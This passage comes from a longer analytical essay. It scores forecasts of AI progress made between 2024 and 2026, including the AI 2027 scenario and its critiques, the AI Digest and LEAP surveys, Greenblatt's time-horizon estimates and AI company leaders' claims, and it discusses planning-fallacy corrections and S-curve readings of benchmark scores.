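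Listing the gaps partly corrects the planning fallacy, because it makes the forecaster consider what a good benchmark score leaves out. But the forecasters had no record of how long similar gaps had taken to close, so their allowance for unknown difficulties, like most slack, was a guess by people who already had a date in mind. They also shortened the total to account for the help researchers would get from AI along the way. If the gaps would take 36 months to close at the present pace and AI doubles that pace on average, the wait is 18 months.

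Any gap might take several times longer than expected to close, so both methods put the median later than the most likely year. A scenario can give each event only one date, and in the team's scenario no gap was unusually large. After allowing for factors outside the models, the forecasters themselves gave medians for the superhuman coder that ranged from about 2028 to the early 2030s. A reader who took the scenario's date of March 2027 as the team's central estimate would have been one to several years too early.

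### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, by December 2028. The horizon required for the milestone therefore has little effect on the forecast date. In the table above, raising it from one month to ten years adds 31 months to the ordinary forecast but only nine to the accelerating one. He argued that the reasons for expecting some acceleration did not support this particular curve, and that the models fitted past data poorly.

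titotal also found problems in the code and its presentation, including a published chart whose curve did not come from the model. He argued that so few data points could fit many different curves, which go on to very different dates. In his view the detail of the simulation made the forecast look better founded than it was, and people shouldn't base important decisions on it.

Lifland acknowledged and corrected some of the errors, but he defended the assumption that growth in the time horizon would accelerate. He argued that a system able to do anything a person can, however long it takes, would have an infinite horizon, so a curve that always stays finite must eventually be wrong. He also argued that people have to plan around some view of the timing, and that a rough explicit model is easier to correct than a hunch. The team replaced the model in December 2025.

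Lifland's argument about infinity shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI ever matches people at every length of task, but not that it will bend in the next three years, which would have to happen for the early dates to be right. titotal's criticism doesn't show that the dates are too early, either. Even without the acceleration, the trend reaches a month-long horizon in 2028, so the dispute matters most for forecasters who think a superhuman coder needs a horizon of years.

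### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only for tasks that AI systems can already do at least a little. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for these tasks, but that forecasters should reason from a task's difficulty if AI can't do it at all. He expects most future economic gains to come from tasks that AI can't yet do at all.

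Economists have often assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI of their time. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out as rules. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published a table of what AI could do. It included none of the abilities that mattered most by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions.

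Erdil finds the same mistake in Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of work that studies considered exposed to language models and assumed that 23% of it would be profitable to automate, or 4.6% of all work. A productivity gain of about 18% on that share adds about 0.8% to output. The result depends mostly on the 20% figure, which describes the AI systems of 2023. If AI learned to do new kinds of work and the exposed share rose to 60%, the same arithmetic would give about 2.4%.

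For tasks without a trend to extrapolate, Erdil returns to comparing AI with the brain. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over a person's first 30 years. The training compute of frontier models passed that amount around 2023, but the models still lacked many human abilities, so he concludes that their algorithms must be worse than the brain's. Evolution produced the brain's algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030.

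He then assumes that the amount of search needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten up to 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰ leaves 15 such steps. A thousandfold increase covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance of finding a good enough algorithm by 2030. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 16%. He halves the 20% in case the model is wrong, then says that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

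Erdil's estimate depends mostly on the even spread over factors of ten, which he offers only as a cautious way of handling ignorance. His upper limit comes from evolution, so anyone who rejects Cotra's evolution anchor has reason to doubt that limit too. Although he presents his approach as the more bullish one, his 10% by 2030 is much lower than the *AI 2027* team would have given, so arguing that trends miss new abilities does not by itself lead to an early date.

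Erdil's approach does better at predicting which tasks come first. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement and perception but very little time for abstract reasoning, so he expects AI to catch up with people sooner in science than in physical work. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected the opposite, predicting that AI would fold laundry decades before it could do Putnam-level mathematics.

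## Forecasts for 2025 and how they scored

The *AI 2027* team and its critics disagree about dates that are still in the future, but many of them also forecast what would happen in 2025. Most of these forecasts were made no more than about a year ahead. Amara's law and the planning fallacy both imply that people will expect too much too soon over a period that short.

### The AI Digest survey

The largest set of forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered its questions about the end of 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave it a 50% chance by 2042.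 If enthusiasm leads people to expect too much in the short run, the AI Digest respondents' forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

In five questions, forecasters predicted the best score on a benchmark. The benchmarks were RE-Bench (AI research tasks), SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems), Cybench (hacking competitions), OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a system starts with, and 1 matches a strong human solution.

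| | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
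| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | About 0.1 |

In the last column, a number above 1 means that the quantity grew faster than the respondents expected. No single correction factor would have helped much with the benchmarks. On the four with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by 10.1 points on average. A forecaster who allowed for the planning fallacy by assuming that each gain would take 1.6 times as long would have predicted only 62.5% of it within the year, and would have missed by 19.1 points on average. Assuming instead that progress would be a quarter faster than the respondents expected would have given an average miss of 10.3 points. The best possible factor, chosen in hindsight, reduces the average miss only to 9.8 points.

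The respondents' reasons help explain why they erred in different directions. On Cybench, many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, so they were forecasting publicity more than capability. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected very high scores because companies worked hard on that test. But all the models that Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required one model to solve more than all of them combined.

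Some of the misses came from old baselines, which make forecasts of a fast-growing quantity too low even when people judge its growth correctly. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, and learned only later that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding the 27-point gain respondents forecast to the correct figure would have given 72% and halved the error. The revenue baseline relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December, the companies' annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue times twelve, was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Starting from $6.4 billion, that growth gives $21.8 billion and closes about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap remains because respondents underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold in a year.

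The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. People who answered before the announcement had a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, which o3 beat a year early. According to Epoch AI, their median was about 30 points too low, and the median of people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because it mixed the two groups. The reported 24% may also have given later respondents too high a starting point, because OpenAI ran the test itself and Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%.

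Two of the other results are also uncertain. The OSWorld team changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so earlier and later scores aren't strictly comparable. The RE-Bench result comes from a model tested on only five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher.

Ajeya Cotra, whose answers ranked third, reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. She noted that this reversed the usual view, in which people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Respondents as a group also expected too little revenue, but they expected too much public concern about AI, and some thought that worries about jobs would push it above 5%. Over this one year, the short-run half of Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's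 effects, held for public concern but not for revenue.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecast was 60% for a higher cybersecurity rating and 65% for a higher autonomy rating, and OpenAI raised both. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts that question as a yes too, but OpenAI had changed its definitions in April 2025, and AI Digest said then that it would be unable to resolve the question. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.14 without this question and 0.26 with it, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

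Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, and the early group averaged −0.01 and the late group 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean, and a year of results cannot settle that disagreement. According to Epoch AI, what the scores mean is a crucial point of disagreement between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away.

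### Ranges that were too narrow

AI Digest also let people add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained the result averaged 81% across the benchmarks, varying from 70% to 87%, but was only 58% for revenue. The benchmark ranges look well calibrated, although only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

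A second survey from the same winter suggests the opposite. The machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini posted about 30 questions on his website in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Half asked for a probability, and half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. The questions concerned 2027 and 2030, so Carlini could not yet score the answers when he published the first results in February 2025, in *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025). But he showed that many of the ranges had to be wrong because they contradicted one another.

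One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Respondents gave ranges they claimed to be 90% sure of. In Carlini's data, at most half of them could be right, whatever the result, although anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving 0% to 100%. Suppose, for example, that of ten people, four answer 50% to 75%, three answer 80% to 95%, and three answer 96% to 100%. No result falls within more than four of these ranges.

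Carlini found the same overconfidence on all of his questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models would never be useful. A single question would be weaker evidence, because people who share a mistaken assumption will all miss together. Neither maxim helps with this error, because moving a date later or earlier shifts a narrow range without widening it.

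Carlini's readers may have done worse than AI Digest's because they were forecasting further ahead. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs, a forecast based on five years of data has a typical error 2.9 times as large five years ahead as one year ahead. People who give a sensible range for next year may not widen it nearly that much for 2030.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

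*AI 2027* predicted a sequence of events, so it can be graded on how fast the world was moving through them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each quantitative prediction. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The table gives some of the predictions they checked, including one that they did not grade with a number.

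| | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted a gain of 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. The actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth of that. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The valuation reached the predicted level about six months after publication instead of two, a third of the predicted pace.

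The overall score depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined such different numbers. Seven of their 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The plain average of all 15 multipliers is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. But if the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged only about 0.53. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by subject and gave each subject equal weight, which produced figures from 0.58 to 0.66. To their credit, they settled on roughly 65%, even though this method made their scenario look worse. They argued that most of the uncertainty about AI's future concerns what a given amount of computing power will achieve, so computing power shouldn't dominate the score.

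Some multipliers depended on what counted as the prediction. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model. But the chart published with the scenario contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

The multiplier for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was very low for another reason. A member of the team explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that it mostly reflected a change of mind about the level of uplift, not its growth. For example, a forecaster might think that AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.2 and predict 1.5 a year later. She then decides that the first figure should have been 1.05 and that the current one is 1.25. Uplift has risen by 0.05 from her original estimate, a sixth of the predicted 0.3, but by 0.2 from the corrected one, or two-thirds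 of the prediction.

In the scenario, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. In July 2026 they added a note saying that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. At that pace, without adjusting for slower growth, the period would run from about August 2027 to the autumn of 2028.

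At 65% of the scenario's pace, events take 1.54 times as long as it allowed, close to the factor of 1.6 for the Waterloo students' theses. At 75%, they take 1.33 times as long. *AI 2027* is the clearest case among the forecasts for 2025 in which adding time would have helped, but it resembles a project plan more than a median forecast because nothing in the scenario takes unusually long, and like most plans, it allowed too little time.

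Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the scenario's verbal predictions were on pace. It had said that agents acting as personal assistants would struggle to get widespread use while coding agents changed the coding profession, and both happened. But some predictions were easy, including a passage about how companies train models to follow a written specification, which was already true when the scenario was published. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) had criticized a website for crediting the scenario with "100% accuracy" partly on the basis of obvious predictions. Other predictions were vague, and a reader complained that Lifland and Kokotajlo had never said how often "frequently" updated models would be updated.

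*AI 2027 tracker* (2026) reports on 53 predictions. Its author works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection to the scenario's authors. AI agents collect the evidence, and the author approves every change to a prediction's status.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author counts 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Without the "emerging" and untestable predictions, the share is 27 of 31, or 87%. That is hard to reconcile with the author's remark that most of the predictions about capabilities were running behind, unless many of those are among the 13 marked "emerging". The individual cases are therefore more informative than the counts. SWE-bench scores rose later than predicted, but Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found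 thousands of previously unknown security flaws, about a year before a fictional model does so in the scenario. The author concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them, but finding security flaws is itself a capability, and Cybench scores also rose faster than predicted. A simpler reading is that AI's hacking ability grew faster than forecasters expected, while its scores on one programming test grew more slowly.

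### Greenblatt's eight-hour horizon

In early 2025 there was a reasonable case for expecting AI progress to accelerate suddenly. AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and several were finishing training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Programming seemed likely to benefit most, because a computer can check whether code works. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought these changes might bring METR's 50% task time horizon to eight hours by August.

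In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Greenblatt revised his views in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but there had been no large jump. He thought even this faster pace might reflect a single step up when o3 came out, with ordinary progress since. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

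Greenblatt then used this to estimate when AI research would be fully automated. At 170 days per doubling, AI would take about four years to reach 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month. He thought it would probably take about two more years to automate research engineering, and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. Together, these estimates put full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

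The first change nearly halves the odds, from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, so he was treating the slower summer as about twice as likely if automation comes after 2029 as if it comes earlier. One reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

The eight-hour horizon arrived about six months later. Greenblatt's extrapolation implies that the best model of August 2025 had a horizon of a little over two hours. With a doubling time of 170 days, the horizon would have grown to about five hours by February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a 95% interval starting at 5.3 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, but Greenblatt's new forecast for those six months was probably too low.

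Greenblatt first expected too much progress over about half a year, then corrected himself and expected too little over the next. New models arrive at irregular intervals, so a forecaster who checks the trend just before a strong release will find it slow. This would have happened in Steinhardt's contest the day before Minerva came out. Missing one milestone by six months is weak evidence about a date several years away, unless it also changes the forecaster's estimate of the long-run trend. Greenblatt's miss changed his estimate only slightly, since 170 days is still faster than the historical rate.

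### Claims by company leaders

The best-known forecasts for 2025 came from people who run AI companies. In March 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months. He added that it may be writing essentially all of the code in 12 months. The 90% forecast, which had a deadline of September 2025, was not hedged with a "may" or limited to any company.

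Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was false as a claim about all code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) tested the more generous reading that he meant only code at Anthropic. Seven months after the prediction, news articles said that he had declared it fulfilled there, but Redwood Research concluded that even this was probably untrue. In January 2026, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a more cautious figure of over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The two numbers may measure different things, and both come from Anthropic. On the generous reading, the milestone came at least a few months late, but nobody outside the company can say exactly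 when.

A January 2025 forecast by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to score. He wrote that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). Because he said "may" and gave no probability, no outcome could prove him wrong. Read as a plain forecast, it was partly right. Observer reports that people were slow to adopt AI agents for browsing and shopping, and that a checkout service OpenAI tried with Walmart gave underwhelming results. Coding agents did much better. By September 2025, Anthropic's was earning over $500 million a year at its current rate, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Whether that "materially" changed companies' output depends on which companies one looks at.

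*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks both claims as missed. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims fail more often than ordinary ones. The less famous forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions* include errors in both directions. In 2023 Jessica Taylor thought that AI would still fail at simple word puzzles similar to one she had written, and she later judged that she had underestimated progress. Another forecaster predicted in 2024 that a model as good as o3 would run on a fairly small amount of memory by the third quarter of 2025. That forecast was close but too early.

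Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that company leaders were mostly the only group to expect too much over the previous 18 months, and only by a little. He adds that someone who had taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Allowing one to three times as long in the same way turns Amodei's three to six months into three to 18, a period that ended in September 2026. On the generous reading, his prediction about code probably came true within that period.

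The rule fits the planning fallacy, since these leaders were forecasting their own companies' work, while most other forecasters were outsiders. But Todd derived the rule from claims whose outcomes he already knew, and a range from no delay to three times the predicted wait is easy to satisfy. The rule also doesn't work for a milestone that is never reached.

Two forecasts that are still open can test Todd's rule. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to 12 months away from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work, Sengupta reports in *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction*. Todd's rule would put that between July 2026 and January 2029. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a more ambitious forecast, which Anthropic sent to the US government in March 2025. The company expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching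 those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That was about two years ahead, so the same multiplier would allow any date up to 2031. The rule works tolerably well for six-month forecasts, but it leaves a range of four years for this one.

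## Expert panels and prediction platforms, 2025 to 2026

AI Digest and Carlini each ran a single survey of whoever chose to answer. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began surveying a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Members get a new survey about once a month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. It can therefore score their short-range forecasts while the long-range ones are still open, and survey the same people again after AI develops in ways they did not expect.

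### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. They are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

Each wave has five or six questions, with background information and usually the latest measured value. For an event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They explain their reasoning in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasts earn prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

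The experts who answered differed somewhat from those the institute invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many who work on AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Employees of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitees, which hardly changed the results. As in the AI Impacts surveys, though, the people who declined may still hold different opinions.

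For 68 of the forecasts, it is clear which direction means faster AI progress. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of these and more in 21%. Superforecasters did not differ significantly from experts in 69% and expected less progress in 26%. In one of the larger gaps, the median expert thought driverless taxis would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters.

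The experts' fields made little difference to their forecasts. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between economists, computer scientists, company employees and policy researchers were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that economists are more sceptical about AI than company employees, although the groups were small enough that the comparisons could have missed moderate differences.

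For some questions, the panel's later opinion decides the answer. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. But the percentage of panelists expected to choose a scenario can differ from the chance that it happens. Suppose a panelist gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance, and thinks 80% of the panel would choose it if it happened and 10% if it didn't. She should answer 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%, or 17%. The institute revised its wording after readers objected, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

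### Forecasts that AI has already reached

Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 and for 2030 have already come true or come close. The table combines figures from the institute with some from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

| | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts 75% and public 50% by the end of 2030 | 40.7% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
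| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after December 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and public 3 by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by generative AI | About 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

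The FrontierMath score passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), so the scores from 2025 and September 2026 aren't strictly comparable. Todd's account of his own forecast also needs checking, because he says he predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but Murphy and colleagues asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If his forecast was for 1 January 2026, it was about nine points too low rather than about 60.

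LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems. When the fourth wave closed on 20 December 2025, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. A reader's comment on the institute's article suggests that such scores vary so much because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only about three more problems than the experts forecast for 2026, which is weak evidence that their forecast was off by five years. A score of 53% would mean eight solved problems, which would be harder to attribute to luck.

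The forecasts of METR's task time horizon are more informative because they show what rate of progress people expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. To reach the 3.4 hours that experts forecast for the end of the year, the horizon had to double about 1.2 times in 255 days, or once every seven months. This matches METR's long-run pace since 2019. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR estimates from data since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours, close to the 6 hours Todd predicted.

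On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast but slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Todd says the three-hour mark was reached in April, perhaps because he uses the model's release date.

The miss on AI-assisted work came mostly from a baseline that was too low. Panelists saw economists' estimate that generative AI had assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024, and their median forecast of about 4% for the end of 2025 implied that this share would double. The economists later revised their estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, which makes the rise to the actual 5.7% growth of about 40%. If the figures are comparable, the panel forecast too low a share even though it overestimated growth, and with the right baseline many panelists would probably have forecast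 too high a share.

On Todd's figures, the revenue forecast was too low, and the same explanation does not account for the error. *AI 2027* also forecast too little revenue, with $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies combined was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he thinks could prove too optimistic.

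Some forecasters overestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath. In February 2025, the combined forecast of 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, with the middle half between 52% and 78.5%. The last estimate, from 22 people, was 42.4%, and the result was 40.7%.

Different people made the ten-month forecast that was too high and the five-year forecast that was too low, although together the two errors resemble Amara's law. In July 2025, the few traders in a play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, put a 41% chance on AI first reaching that score in 2026, more than on any other year. This long-range forecast was about right, so forecasts made more than a year ahead weren't always too low.

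### Two explanations for the misses

In October 2026 Todd compared how the main groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had underestimated it somewhat less. His ranking fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits LEAP, where superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. In LEAP's eighth wave, superforecasters expected slightly faster growth in the task time horizon than experts did. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by then.

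He gives two reasons for his own errors. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the older one, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. The panel's median forecasts for the time horizon in April 2026 fit this explanation well, since they imply a full return to the older pace.

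Betting on a return to an old trend is often sensible because unusually fast growth usually slows down, but a forecaster who bets this way on every AI question will be wrong on all of them at once if the fast trend lasts. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that forecasting experts disagree about what to conclude from the misses of 2022 to 2026. Some count them as one large correlated failure and expect later forecasts to do better. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it a little, works less well in AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. The first view becomes harder to defend with each new miss. The institute published its finding that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in September 2025, two months before the panel made its low forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro.

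Todd's second explanation is that he read benchmark scores as if they lay on a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% looks like two points, so a forecaster might expect the same amount of progress to raise a score of 10% to 12%. Todd says she should expect about 20%, because the score has doubled. Doubling can't continue past 50%, however, so an S-shaped curve works better. On the usual S-curve, equal steps of progress multiply the odds of solving a problem by the same factor. At 2% the odds are 2 to 98, and at 4% they are 4 to 96, so the factor is

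(4/96) ÷ (2/98) ≈ 2.04.

Applied to a score of 10%, the same step gives 18.5%. The table shows where repeated steps lead.

| Steps of equal progress | Straight line | Doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 7 | 16% | Over 100% | 75% |
| 9 | 20% | Over 100% | 93% |

After seven steps, the straight line reaches 16% and the S-curve 75%. The mistake matters most for forecasts that start from a very low score, such as FrontierMath forecasts made before o3, when the record was 2%.

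The experts' median forecast was that the best FrontierMath score would reach 75% at the end of 2030, which implies that they expected progress to slow down. The best score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, an average of two points a month. At that rate, the 19% baseline that panelists saw in the summer of 2025 would reach 75% before the end of 2027. Some experts argued that the fastest progress was over and that scores were approaching the flat top of an S-curve. But a score of 19% is on the lower half of such a curve, where progress in points is still speeding up, and another expert gave this as a reason for a high forecast.

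### Why the same panel dates AGI to about 2050

In the eighth wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, and they also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100.

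These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than unconditional dates would be. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall probability of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the experts' answers for 2050 and 2065 reaches that level in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

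These dates may mean that people underestimate AI more the further ahead they forecast, and the panel's time-horizon forecasts support that reading. The experts expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 but gave eight hours a 50% chance only by 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. The experts' forecasts imply 1.2 doublings in the three to four years after 2026, or one every 29 to 39 months, whereas their forecast for 2026 assumed one every seven months. Even at the seven-month pace, the time horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 to eight hours by about February 2027.

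It is too early to say that the experts' eight-hour date was too late. AI has already passed some benchmark forecasts for 2030, but this is weaker evidence that forecasts were too low overall, because those that were too high, perhaps including the one for driverless taxis, can't be proved wrong until 2030.

The panel's demanding definition of AGI may also have contributed to its late date, but strict wording alone can't explain why that date is later than the one for AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Under the panel's definition, AGI has not arrived if AI still does worse than the best professionals in even one non-physical occupation. HLMI sounds even harder to reach because it includes physical tasks, yet researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave it a 50% chance by 2042. The definitions differ in other ways, and so do the people who answered. The panel's definition also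 names occupations, which may have made its date later, since naming occupations in earlier surveys produced much later dates than naming tasks.

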